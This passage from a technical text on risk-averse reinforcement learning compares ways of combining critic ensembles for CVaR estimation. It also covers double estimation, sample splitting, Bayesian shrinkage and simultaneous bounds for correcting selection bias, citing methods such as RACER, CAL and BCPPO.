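Truncation lowers an estimate according to the spread of its atoms, so the shortcut's estimate stays at 10 after ten lucky trips. To protect the robot there, a safety margin has to depend on how little data the robot has about the shortcut. The usual approach is to train an ensemble of several critics for the same task and use their disagreement as a measure of estimation uncertainty. If the critics disagree about an action's tail, the agent assumes a worse tail than the critics' average prediction.

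### Four ways to combine the critics

Suppose there are $E$ critics. Let $F_i$ be critic $i$'s return distribution for an action, $C_i$ its CVaR, and $q_{i,m}$ the $m$-th lowest of its $M$ atoms. A bar marks an average over critics and SD a standard deviation over critics. Four common scores are:

- the minimum, $\min_i C_i$
- the mean minus $k$ standard deviations, $\bar C - k\,\mathrm{SD}_i(C_i)$
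- a bound for each quantile, averaged over the tail, $\frac{1}{\alpha M}\sum_{m \le \alpha M}\big[\bar q_m - k\,\mathrm{SD}_i(q_{i,m})\big]$
- the CVaR of the pooled distribution, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\frac{1}{E}\sum_i F_i\big)$

For costs, the minimum becomes a maximum, the minus signs become plus signs, and the tail is the highest $\alpha$ fraction.

*Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic* (Nauman and Cygan, 2025) points out that the minimum of two critics equals their mean minus exactly one standard deviation. For the same $k$, the quantile-by-quantile bound is never higher than the mean of the critics' CVaRs minus $k$ standard deviations, because it subtracts the disagreement at each quantile before averaging, when disagreements can cancel. COX-Q uses the same per-quantile means and standard deviations, and for costs Li and colleagues keep only the quantiles in the bad tail.

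The pooled distribution needs no $k$. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) proves that the pooled distribution's CVaR is never above the average of the critics' CVaRs. It can be lower than every critic's CVaR, because the pooled tail contains the worst outcomes that any critic predicts.

These rules can choose different actions. Suppose the robot has five critics with ten atoms each, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $k = 1$. All five agree that the road has a CVaR of 6. For a shortcut, four critics put every atom at 10 and the fifth puts its lowest atom at −20. For a back alley, three critics put every atom at 6.5, while the other two put the lowest atom at 3 and the rest at 10. The scores are:

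| Route | Average CVaR | Minimum | Mean − 1 SD | Bound per quantile | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Alley | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Shortcut | 7.0 | −5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

The minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation both choose the alley, because all five critics give it a CVaR of 6.5 even though they disagree about the shape of its tail. The per-quantile bound penalizes that disagreement and chooses the road. The pooled rule chooses the shortcut, which is the worst choice if the fifth critic is right.

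At $\alpha = 0.2$, pooling gives no protection on the shortcut. It reduces the fifth critic's 10% crash probability to 2%, and the tail has room for all the crashes that any critic predicts, so the pooled CVaR equals the average of the critics' CVaRs. Pooling adds caution only when the critics disagree about where the tail ends. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the fifth critic's tail consists entirely of crashes, and the pooled CVaR is −2, well below the average of 4. At $\alpha = 1$, pooling adds no caution. Stachowicz and Levine also prove an upper limit on the gap between the average and the pooled CVaR, based on how far each critic's tail lies from the pooled tail. A large limit does not guarantee a margin, since for the shortcut at $\alpha = 0.2$ the limit is 4.8 but the gap is zero.

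### What disagreement misses

Averaging critics reduces selection bias only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose that each critic's error for an action has variance $s^2$ and that any two critics' errors for the same action have correlation $\rho$. The average of $E$ critics then has an error variance of

$$\rho s^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,s^2}{E} .$$

Adding critics shrinks the second term but not the first. The variance between critics estimates only $(1-\rho)s^2$, so disagreement contains no information about the shared error. The correlation $\rho$ between critics is different from the correlation between actions discussed earlier, which reduces selection bias.

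With ten identical actions and 100 episodes each, the standard error was about 0.25 and the selection bias was 0.38. The table shows results for five critics whose errors each have a standard deviation of about 0.25 and are independent between actions. The last column shows how many standard deviations the agent would have to subtract from the chosen action's average to remove the selection bias.

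| Correlation between critics | Selection bias of the average | Typical disagreement (SD) | $k$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0 | none is enough |

As the correlation between the critics' errors rises, the bias grows and disagreement among the critics becomes a weaker warning of it. If all five critics make identical errors, they agree perfectly and the bias is as large as with a single critic. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of critics would leave a bias of 0.27.

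Critics trained on the same data share the errors caused by chance in that data. To make their errors differ, designers vary the starting weights, the training samples or the training process. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses random starting weights and noisy training to diversify its reward critics. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a method for automated driving, randomly leaves some samples out of each critic's training so that the critics do not become identical.

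Training critics on different samples does not help with a disaster that is missing from the data. Suppose each critic learns from ten trips drawn at random, with repetition, from the ten recorded trips through a shortcut. If none of the recorded trips crashed, no sample contains a crash, and all the critics estimate a CVaR of 10, apart from differences in how the networks fit the data. If one recorded trip crashed, some samples contain no crash and others contain several, and the critics' estimates average −3.7 with a standard deviation of 11.7. The margin therefore penalizes a shortcut with a recorded crash but not one whose recorded trips avoided a crash by luck.

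Critics do disagree more in some regions where training data is missing. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) removed one region of states and actions from the training data for 15 fixed policies and retrained the cost critics. They then measured how well disagreement identified the missing region in new episodes, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Removing the region raised the AUC by 0.17 and 0.10 in their two comparisons. The gains were 0.13 and 0.11 relative to critics trained with artificial noise in their targets. However, Hou and colleagues warn that agreement can reflect a shared bias and that disagreement can reflect harmless instability in training.

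Their five critics also share a training target, so an error in that target affects all five, even though each is trained on a different random 80% of the samples. In RACER, each critic instead learns from its own estimate at the next state, which lets an early difference between critics persist.

### CAL and other upper bounds on cost

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used disagreement to correct an agent's underestimated costs. They started from SAC-Lagrangian (SACLag in the driving results above), which raises its cost penalty when estimated cost exceeds a limit. If the estimate is too low, the penalty falls when it should rise. On two example tasks, the critic's estimates during training were far below the average discounted cost of 100 episodes under the current policy, and the policy often broke the limit.

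Selection is a more likely cause here than in the on-policy algorithms that MICE builds on. SAC-Lagrangian learns from stored data, but its targets use the current actor's next action, and that actor is trained to choose actions with low estimated costs. Wu and colleagues also blame the mismatch between the stored data and the current policy, and the measurement does not separate the two causes.

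Their algorithm, CAL, replaces the cost estimate in the actor's objective with

$$\bar Q_C + k\,\mathrm{SD}_i\big(Q_{C,i}\big),$$

where $Q_{C,i}$ is critic $i$'s estimate of the mean cost. The critics use the same data and differ only in their starting weights. CAL also adds a term to the objective that strengthens the penalty as soon as the cost bound exceeds the limit. This makes training more stable, which in turn reduces the disagreement.

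Without the margin ($k = 0$), the agent broke the cost limit much more often, and on two of the navigation tasks it never learned a policy that respected the limit. Raising $k$ generally lowered cost, but too large a value also reduced reward. Adding critics lowered cost slightly, and the benefit was clear mainly on a harder task. Across the benchmarks, with six random seeds each, CAL learned faster than the other off-policy algorithms, including WCSAC, which controls the CVaR of cost and assumes costs are normally distributed.

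On a simulated hopping robot, CAL's upper bound started well above the true cost and approached it as training progressed. On a navigation task with rare costs, the bound did not start too high, which Wu and colleagues attribute to rare costs being harder to learn. The margin was therefore weakest early in training on the task with rare costs, where an agent concerned with tail risk needs it most.

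CAL also set bids for 47,244 advertisers on a commercial advertising platform over four weeks, and could update its policy only once a week. In the last two weeks, it violated advertisers' targets for return on investment in 18.2% and 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the four other algorithms. Despite its caution about costs, it brought in more than twice as much revenue as any of them. No version without the margin ran on the platform, so the test does not show how the margin itself affected revenue.

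*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same bound when an agent learns from a fixed data set. During training, the bound determines whether the next update should pursue reward, reduce cost or balance the two. The agent stayed within the cost limit on all four locomotion tasks in the paper's main comparison. But the method also raises cost estimates directly and keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior. Because the paper also reports no results for different values of $k$, we don't know how much the disagreement among critics contributed.

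In BCPPO, disagreement among the critics affects only the actor, not the critics' targets. Hou and colleagues derive the penalty from a formula for the average amount by which a normally distributed quantity exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the critics' mean, so the penalty is a constant times the standard deviation. BCPPO's three risk settings change only that constant. With the default settings, the actor adds about 0.002 standard deviations to the cost, compared with 0.5 in CAL's example tasks.

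In 175 training runs on five tasks, no competing algorithm had both a higher average return and a lower average cost CVaR than BCPPO. The evidence that the disagreement penalty caused this is weak. When Hou and colleagues removed the penalty, the average CVaR did not get worse on every task, and using ten critics gave no clear gain over five. The penalty also acts only when the agent is already penalizing mean cost, which on one task happened in 0.1% of logged updates. Each CVaR figure came from 20 test episodes at a level of 5%, so it was the cost of the worst episode.

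Several methods use an ensemble to check or correct the policy's proposed actions. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four cost estimates, so a single low estimate cannot make an action look safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) filters actions by a CVaR-based estimate of the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps, and uses estimation uncertainty to set the strength of the filter. The driving framework also adjusts its safety constraints according to uncertainty, but it adds critic disagreement to outcome randomness, and the sum cannot distinguish a road with unpredictable traffic from one that the car has rarely driven.

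### RACER's high-speed driving

RACER applies the pooled rule to a roughly one-tenth-scale car that learns to drive fast off-road by trial and error. Each critic represents returns as C51 does, and the actor maximizes the CVaR of the pooled distribution. As further safeguards, RACER adds a training term that spreads out the predicted returns for actions beyond the current speed limit, and it starts with a low limit that it raises only when the estimated CVaR improves.

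On a real figure-eight course, RACER crashed twice during training, both times at low speed. Ordinary soft actor-critic crashed four times, twice at more than 2 meters per second. RACER also ended up faster, at 3.32 meters per second versus 2.92. With so few crashes, the difference could be due to chance, but the simulations produced many more failures to compare. The table shows the number of failures (rollovers for the cars and falls for the running robot) during 250,000 training steps, averaged over five runs, with the final speed in meters per second in brackets.

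| Algorithm | Car, flat ground | Car, bumpy ground | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 287 (5.87) | 363 (4.23) | 152 (7.67) |
| RACER | 69 (6.81) | 100 (4.59) | 11 (9.61) |
| RACER without estimation uncertainty | 122 (6.10) | 165 (4.60) | 23 (9.49) |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 (6.92) | 152 (4.67) | 26 (9.35) |

Accounting for estimation uncertainty cut the car's rollovers by about 40%. Most of the improvement over soft actor-critic remained without this step, so much of it came from CVaR and the adaptive limits. The comparison also appears to remove the ensemble and the extra training term together, so the effect of disagreement alone is unknown.

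In one simulated rollover, only one critic in the ensemble predicted the failure. The mean return stayed high, but the pooled CVaR fell sharply. The rule should work this way, but it needs at least one critic to predict the danger. Stachowicz and Levine counted failures but did not compare estimated with actual CVaR, so the experiments don't show how much selection bias remained.

### Margins based on the amount of evidence

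Some offline methods lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions whether or not the critics disagree. CODAC (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) penalizes the predicted return quantiles of actions outside the data. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues proved that the learned quantiles are lower bounds on the true ones under suitable conditions. The resulting CVaR estimates are then lower bounds at every level too. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative model to produce unsafe or unfamiliar actions, then raises their estimated costs and lowers their estimated rewards. The protection depends on whether the model generates the actions that the policy would otherwise choose.

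A margin can also depend on how many observations support an estimate. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build such a margin from credal sets. A distribution counts as plausible, and belongs to the set, if it explains the data nearly as well as the best one does. If $n$ trips have all passed without a crash, the best explanation is a crash rate of zero. A rate of $p$ makes the record $(1-p)^n$ times as likely, so the set contains every rate up to

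$$p_{\max} = 1 - \ell^{1/n},$$

where $\ell$ is the lowest relative likelihood that still counts as plausible. With $\ell = 0.05$, ten clean trips leave crash rates of up to 26% in the set. At that rate the shortcut's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is −20, so an agent that guards against the worst plausible rate takes the road.

Löhr and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated driving task on a grid. Drives on the short route, which crosses three hazardous cells, crash about 27% of the time but earn a higher average reward than drives on a longer, safe detour. Three agents plan from a fixed data set that covers the safe cells well and contains a varying number of observations of each hazardous cell. One agent maximizes average reward under the estimated crash rates, another optimizes CVaR under the same estimates, and the third optimizes CVaR under the worst crash rates in the credal sets.

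The agent that maximized average reward always took the short route. The CVaR agent with point estimates also drove into the hazard as long as the data contained no crash there, because it estimated the crash rate as zero. It took the detour once the data showed the danger. The CVaR agent with credal sets never crashed, no matter how few observations it had. The two CVaR agents differed only in how they treated estimation uncertainty, so this experiment isolates the effect of that treatment more clearly than the RACER comparison.

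This is easy in the grid because the agent can count crashes in each cell. With a neural network, Löhr and colleagues instead count the training examples whose internal representations are close to that of the input. In a test on blood-cell images, their method's sets grew much larger as the images became more corrupted. The sets from competing methods, several of which rely on ensembles, grew only slightly even though accuracy fell. But this method will also be overconfident if the network represents a dangerous state as similar to familiar safe ones.

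### The price of pessimism

A margin that protects the robot from a dangerous shortcut also keeps it away from a safe one. With $\ell = 0.05$ and no crashes, the credal estimate of a shortcut's CVaR rises above the road's 6 only after 111 trips. A robot that avoids the shortcut never makes those trips, so it may keep taking the road indefinitely even if the shortcut is safe. The grid experiment does not measure this loss because its short route was dangerous.

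Too much caution also reduces reward when the danger is real. In RACER's simulations, moderate risk aversion made the car faster than no risk aversion, but speed fell steeply when CVaR covered only the worst 5% of returns or less. Guo and colleagues note that an upper bound on cost narrows the set of policies the agent considers acceptable. On one of their tasks, the learned policy incurred no cost, although the constraint allowed some.

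No fixed value of $k$ gives a known level of protection. In the example with ten identical actions, the $k$ needed to offset the selection bias ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 depending on the correlation between critics, which can't be determined from the critics' estimates alone. Taking the minimum over critics also sets a $k$ implicitly, and this $k$ increases with the number of critics. With independent normal errors, the minimum is on average 0.56 error standard deviations below the true value for two critics, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

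The effect of $k$ also depends on where the algorithm applies it. A margin used only to choose actions lowers each estimate once, but a margin in the training targets accumulates, as optimism does. If the margin lowers every target by 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimates settle 10 too low. Nauman and Cygan describe the accumulated penalty as a discounted sum of the critics' future disagreement. An agent can therefore avoid even a well-known action if it leads to states where the critics disagree.

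### Using optimism to explore

One response to excessive caution is to let the agent explore optimistically during training. Keramati and colleagues do this for CVaR by making the return distribution look better where the agent has little data. Their algorithm replaces the estimated probability $F(x)$ of a return of at most $x$ with

$$\tilde F(x) = \max\left\{F(x) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}},\; 0\right\}$$

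for returns below the maximum possible value. Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action and $c$ sets the degree of optimism. The formula removes probability from the worst outcomes and assigns it to the best possible return. The agent then chooses the action with the highest CVaR under the altered distribution.

Suppose one in ten trips through a shortcut has ended in a crash and $c = 0.5$. After ten trips, the formula removes 16% of the probability from the bottom of the distribution, which eliminates the crash from the estimate and raises the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ from −5 to 10. After 100 trips with the same crash rate, the formula removes only 5%, and the CVaR is 2.5. The robot keeps trying the shortcut until it has enough evidence to reject it, whereas a pessimistic robot might never try it.

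Keramati and colleagues tested the algorithm on a machine-replacement problem and on simulated treatment of HIV and type 1 diabetes. It learned policies with good CVaR much faster than agents that explored at random. In the diabetes simulations, they tuned the algorithm on one patient and tested it on three others. The share of training episodes with a severe medical condition fell from 11.2% to 4.2% for one patient, 2.3% to 1.4% for another and 3.3% to 1.7% for the third. The optimistic agent had fewer bad episodes overall because it found a good policy sooner. Keramati and colleagues intend the method for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic, so it suits a simulator but not a real loading yard.

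An agent can also explore optimistically and learn pessimistically. Nauman and Cygan's Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic has two actors. One collects the data and uses a high estimate, the critics' mean plus a multiple of their disagreement. The other uses a low estimate, supplies the next actions for the training targets, and is the one Nauman and Cygan evaluate. A further term limits how far the two actors can differ.

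On 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, the algorithm needed 60% as many steps to match the final performance of the best competing model-free method. When the optimistic actor also did the pessimistic actor's job, performance on a subset of 15 tasks fell to between 8% and 17% of the full algorithm's. These tests measured average return and success, not tail risk. The optimistic actor also seeks out actions on which the critics disagree, so in a real loading yard it could cause the crashes that the pessimistic actor is meant to avoid.

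## Choosing on one sample and estimating risk on another

A margin based on disagreement lowers the estimate of the chosen action, but that estimate still comes from the same trips that made the action look good. The robot could instead choose a shortcut using one set of trips and estimate its risk from another. Good luck in the first set would then not affect the second estimate.

### The double estimator

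The double estimator, which van Hasselt (2010) introduced in *Double Q-learning*, randomly divides the observations of each option into samples A and B and computes an estimate from each. It chooses the option with the highest A estimate and reports that option's B estimate. If the two samples are independent and the estimates are unbiased, the reported value equals the chosen option's true value on average. Van Hasselt proved that this average never exceeds the best option's true value, and that it is lower if the procedure sometimes picks an inferior option.

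Double Q-learning keeps two tables of action values and randomly picks one to update at each step. When it updates table A, it uses A to choose the next action and B to estimate that action's value. Van Hasselt tested the algorithm on roulette, with 170 bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents per dollar on average, and an option to stop playing for $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. Double Q-learning converged much faster and showed no significant underestimation, as one would expect when nearly all the options are equally good and picking the wrong one makes little difference.

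### Two critics for the tail

For a risk-averse agent, critic A picks the action with the highest estimated CVaR and critic B supplies all the atoms for the target:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a'} \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}{}^{A}_{\alpha}(s',a'), \qquad \text{target}_j = r + \gamma\,\theta^{B}_j(s',a^{*}) .$$

Write $C(a)$ for the true CVaR of an action, $\hat C^{B}(a)$ for critic B's estimate and $b(a)$ for the plug-in bias of that estimate. If B's errors are independent of A's choice, then

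$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat C^{B}(a^{*}) - C(a^{*})\big] = \sum_a P(a^{*}=a)\,b(a) .$$

The selection bias is gone, but the plug-in bias remains.

If the critics' errors for the same action have correlation $\rho$, a fraction $\rho$ of the selection bias remains, assuming equally good actions and normal errors of equal size. The errors are hard to keep independent during training. Each critic's targets contain the other's estimates, so an error in B soon enters A even if the two learn from different trips.

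*Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) measured how much independence matters for estimates of mean returns. Double DQN, the standard neural version of double Q-learning, trains one critic. That critic picks the action and an older copy of it estimates the value, so their errors are closely related. The paper compared Double DQN with two versions that train two critics. Across 57 Atari games, the version whose critics shared most of their network overestimated slightly less than Double DQN. The version with two separate networks overestimated much less and usually underestimated. Both scored higher than Double DQN overall.

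Making the critics more independent did not always help, however. In tests on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each critic its own stored experience. When the critics shared a network, this reduced overestimation further but left scores about the same. With separate networks, scores fell on every game but one. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the two networks became too different.

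*ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) applies double estimation to whole return distributions, though its agent still picks actions by the mean. The learning target mixes the distributions of both critics. The critic that didn't choose the action gets a weight of 75% if the estimated return variance of the action being updated is well above the average for its state, 25% if it is well below, and 50% otherwise. On ten Atari games, this was more stable than either ordinary or double estimation. On simulated robots, it performed worse than the simpler method of using the lower of two critics' estimates.

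Variance is a poor guide to how much to correct the estimate for the robot's lucky shortcut. After ten clean trips, all the shortcut's atoms are at 10, so its estimated variance is zero and the rule corrects its estimate least.

### Splitting 100 episodes in half

In the example with ten identical actions and 100 episodes each, the agent could use 50 episodes per action to choose and the other 50 to estimate the chosen action's CVaR. This removes the selection bias of 0.38. The standard error of the reported CVaR rises from about 0.25 to 0.35, and the plug-in bias rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

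The table compares this split with using all 100 episodes for both choosing the action and estimating its risk, for ten actions and for two. The last column combines the average error and the scatter into a root-mean-square error. The figures use the large-sample approximation, so they are rough for a tail that contains only two or three of the 50 episodes.

| Actions | Episodes used | Average error | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
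|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All 100 for both | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 50 to choose, 50 to estimate | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2 | All 100 for both | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 50 to choose, 50 to estimate | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Splitting the sample makes the risk estimate more accurate with ten actions but less accurate with two, where there is little selection bias to remove. Splitting may still be worthwhile with two actions if a bias toward underestimating risk is more dangerous than added noise.

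The agent also chooses less well with half the data. If two actions' CVaRs differ by 0.5, the agent picks the better one 92% of the time with 100 episodes per action, but only 84% of the time with 50. Leaving plug-in bias aside, the split estimate is then correct on average for the chosen action but 0.08 below the CVaR of the better one. This is harmless in a single decision, but it is a pessimistic bias in a training target that should contain the best achievable value. Under the recursion for accumulated bias, 0.08 per step grows to nearly 8 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

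Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data by repeating the split with different parts held out and averaging the results. Iyengar and colleagues note that when the data are divided into a few large parts, the average is too pessimistic, because each round chooses on less data than the final decision will use. Holding out one observation at a time nearly removes this bias but requires one optimization per observation.

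### When the second half is clean too

Splitting protects much less well against rare disasters. In the example where each of ten actions returns −100 in 1% of episodes and 0 otherwise, almost every agent will find an action with no disasters in its first 50 episodes. The second 50 episodes of that action also contain no disasters with probability $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. In those cases the agent still reports a CVaR of 0, although the true value is −20.

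Without splitting, the agent would report 0 about 99% of the time. Splitting lowers this to about 61%. It also makes the estimate almost exactly right on average, because the other 39% of agents see at least one disaster and report −40 or worse. But an agent that makes the decision once gets only one estimate, which will most likely be 0, indicating no danger.

The agent needs 299 new episodes of the chosen action to have only a 5% chance of missing the rare loss in the second sample. It doesn't need them for the other nine actions, so sampling after the choice takes far fewer episodes than reserving a large sample for every action.

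The second sample also loses its value for estimating risk if the agent uses it to choose. Suppose the agent rejects any action with a disaster in the second half of its data and tries the next. It will soon find an action with no disasters in either half, and the estimate will again be 0 almost every time. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) describes the same temptation in machine learning, where people often use cross-validation on the same data both to select a model and to judge its accuracy.

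### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction uses all the data both to choose an action and to estimate its risk. Applied to CVaR, it moves each estimate toward the prior mean $m$, keeping a fraction $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$ of its distance from $m$. The mean and variance of true CVaRs among actions of this kind are $m$ and $t^2$, and $s^2$ is the error variance of the estimate.

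If the prior is correct, the shrunken estimate is the average true CVaR among all cases that would have produced the same data. Since the agent's choice depends only on the data, choosing the highest shrunken estimate adds no bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof of this and shows that choosing this way yields at least as much value on average as choosing by the raw estimates.

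Shrinking estimates toward a prior mean can reverse their ranking when some actions have more data than others. For example, one action might have 1,000 episodes, an estimated CVaR of −2.10 and a standard error of 0.08, while another has 100 episodes, an estimate of −1.90 and a standard error of 0.25. With a prior mean of −2.50 and a prior standard deviation of 0.25, the first estimate keeps 91% of its distance from the prior mean and becomes −2.14. The second keeps half and becomes −2.20. Shrinkage therefore changes the choice from the second action to the first.

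A designer who doesn't know $m$ and $t^2$ can estimate them from the actions. Scatter among the estimates beyond what the standard errors explain suggests real differences between actions. In the example with ten identical actions, there is usually little extra scatter, so this method pulls the estimates close to their common average. Assuming normal errors of known size, that reduces the selection bias from 0.38 to about 0.06 without setting aside any episodes.

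A wrong prior can do more harm than no correction. If earlier tasks were safer, the designer might assume a mean of −1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for those ten actions. Each estimate would then move halfway towards −1.50. Half the selection bias would remain (0.19), and the prior would add 0.28, for a total bias of 0.47. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian analysis may be especially sensitive to the prior after selection. It proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce that sensitivity.

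The problem is worst for rare disasters, because a short record contains so little evidence about them that the prior can determine the choice. Suppose a robot has made ten trips through a shortcut without crashing. If its prior treats every crash rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its expected crash rate is now one in twelve. The shortcut's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is then −2.5, so the robot takes the road, whose CVaR is 6. If its prior is instead equivalent to one crash in 100 earlier trips, the expected rate is 0.9% and the shortcut's CVaR is 8.6, so the robot takes the shortcut.

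The normal formula would not correct this estimate if the robot calculated $s^2$ from the sample. Ten identical returns have a sample variance of zero, so the estimate of 10 would keep its full weight. The error variance has to come from a model that allows for crashes the robot has not seen.

### Analytic corrections

Iyengar and colleagues' Optimizer's Information Criterion estimates the bias by calculation and subtracts it. It generalizes the Akaike Information Criterion, which statisticians use to adjust a model's fit for the number of parameters it has. For a decision $x$ that varies continuously, such as a steering angle, with sampled cost $h(x)$, the leading term in the simplest case is

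$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(h'(x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[h''(x)\big]} ,$$

evaluated at the best decision. The bias is large when the slope of the cost varies greatly between observations, which moves the apparent optimum around, and when the average cost curve is flat, which lets it move far.

To check the formula, suppose that the ideal steering angle varies between trips with variance 1, and that the cost is the squared difference between the chosen angle and the ideal one. The angle that looks best on 100 trips has an average estimated cost of 0.99 but an average true cost of 1.01. The formula gives the same difference, 0.02.

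The method needs independent observations, a known cost function and enough mathematical detail about the decision rule to calculate how the decision responds to each observation, but it solves the optimization problem only once. Iyengar and colleagues tested it on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, where the investor had to choose how strongly to guard against errors in the data. The criterion tracked the true cost closely enough to find the best setting. The uncorrected estimate of the cost was too low, and the estimate from five-fold cross-validation was too high. Holding out one observation at a time worked about as well as the criterion but took much more computation.

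This correction suits an actor that adjusts a continuous action around a single best value, but not one that chooses among ten separate, equally good actions. Separate actions have no slope or curvature between them, and the selection bias shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a correction proportional to $1/n$ misses most of it.

*Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* addresses the plug-in bias instead. Entropic risk for a loss $L$ is

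$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa L}\big] ,$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means more risk aversion. The correction has three steps:

1. Fit a distribution to the observed losses.
2. Draw many samples of the original size from the fitted distribution and estimate the risk from each.
3. Compare these estimates with the fitted distribution's own risk, and add the typical shortfall to the original estimate.

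The aim is an estimate that is too low only about half the time. Resampling the observed losses directly does not achieve this because the samples never contain a loss worse than the worst one observed. Fitting the distribution by maximum likelihood, the standard method, also did not correct the bias enough. The paper therefore uses mixtures of normal distributions, fitted with special attention to the tail.

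In one of the paper's examples, an insurer faces losses that average 2.4, and the correct premium at the highest risk aversion considered is 3.27. The uncorrected estimate was clearly too low, even with 500 observed losses. In a larger insurance problem, the paper corrected the cross-validation risk estimates before using them to decide how cautious the insurer should be. The correction led to higher, more accurate premiums and significantly lower risk on new data.

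An agent could likewise choose on one sample, estimate CVaR on another and then correct that estimate for plug-in bias. The paper suggests that its approach may extend to other risk measures but does not test it on CVaR. The correction also depends on the fitted tail. If all 100 returns in a sample are zero, the distribution fitted to them contains no disasters and would predict no shortfall.

### Several decisions in a row

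These corrections assume independent observations of each decision's outcome, which a critic that learns by bootstrapping does not have. An analytic correction for such a critic would have to calculate how an error at one state changes the choices and tails at every earlier state. Neither the Optimizer's Information Criterion nor the entropic-risk correction does this.

Sample splitting extends more easily to multi-step problems if the designer divides the data by complete episodes. Steps in one episode are affected by the same random events, so dividing them between the two halves would make the estimates dependent. The agent learns a policy from the first half, and the designer then freezes that policy and trains a new critic on the second. The critic's targets use the next action from the frozen policy and the atoms from the critic's own estimates. Because the second half had no influence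 on the policy, selection bias cannot build up from step to step, as it can when two critics learn from each other. But the second half must contain enough examples of the actions the policy takes. Where it doesn't, the critic has to extrapolate, and its errors there may again resemble those that made the policy choose those actions.

### Bounds that hold for every action at once

Another approach is to calculate a lower bound on the CVaR of every action instead of an unbiased estimate. If all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability, the bound for the chosen action holds with at least that probability, however the agent chooses.

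The simplest way to cover all the actions at once is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. With ten actions, each bound may have only a 0.5% chance of failing. For normal errors, that means subtracting 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.64, or 0.64 instead of 0.41 in the example with ten identical actions. The chosen action's average estimate of −1.63 becomes a bound of −2.27, compared with the true value of −2.06. With a 50–50 split, the agent needs only one bound, but the standard error is larger and the average bound is about −2.54. Covering all ten actions therefore lowers the average bound less here than giving up half the data.

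When disasters are rare, covering ten actions instead of one makes the bounds much wider. The highest disaster rate compatible with 100 episodes without a disaster rises from 3% to 5.2%. This is more than the whole tail at $\alpha = 0.05$, so the bound is −100 even for an action with no observed disasters, which is correct but doesn't help the agent choose.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) derives simultaneous bounds on the CVaR of prediction losses for a harder case, in which past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. For example, a hospital assessing a model that predicts complications may not know what happened to patients who were later treated elsewhere. With a chosen probability, the bounds hold for every candidate model in a class at once, so they remain valid even if the user picks a model after seeing them.

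Mansouri's intervals account for sampling error, which shrinks with more data, and for missing outcomes, which leave uncertainty however many records of the same kind the user collects. The user limits this second source of uncertainty by assuming that the odds of a bad outcome differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$ between recorded and missing cases with the same known characteristics. For example, if half the recorded outcomes are bad and $\Gamma = 2$, between a third and two thirds of the missing ones may be bad. The user cannot tell from the data whether the chosen $\Gamma$ is large enough.

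Recovering some of the missing outcomes reduces the second part. In a test on loan data with known repayments, Mansouri hid some outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them, starting with those that mattered most for the tail. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about losses beyond a fixed threshold, compared with 16% when the recovered outcomes were chosen at random.

The robot's logs have a similar gap if other drivers avoided a shortcut whenever it looked dangerous. But the proofs assume that outcomes take one of two values, that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that every case had some chance of being recorded. They do not cover returns that depend on a sequence of actions. The intervals also widen as the tail fraction shrinks.

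### Simulator, fixed data or live learning

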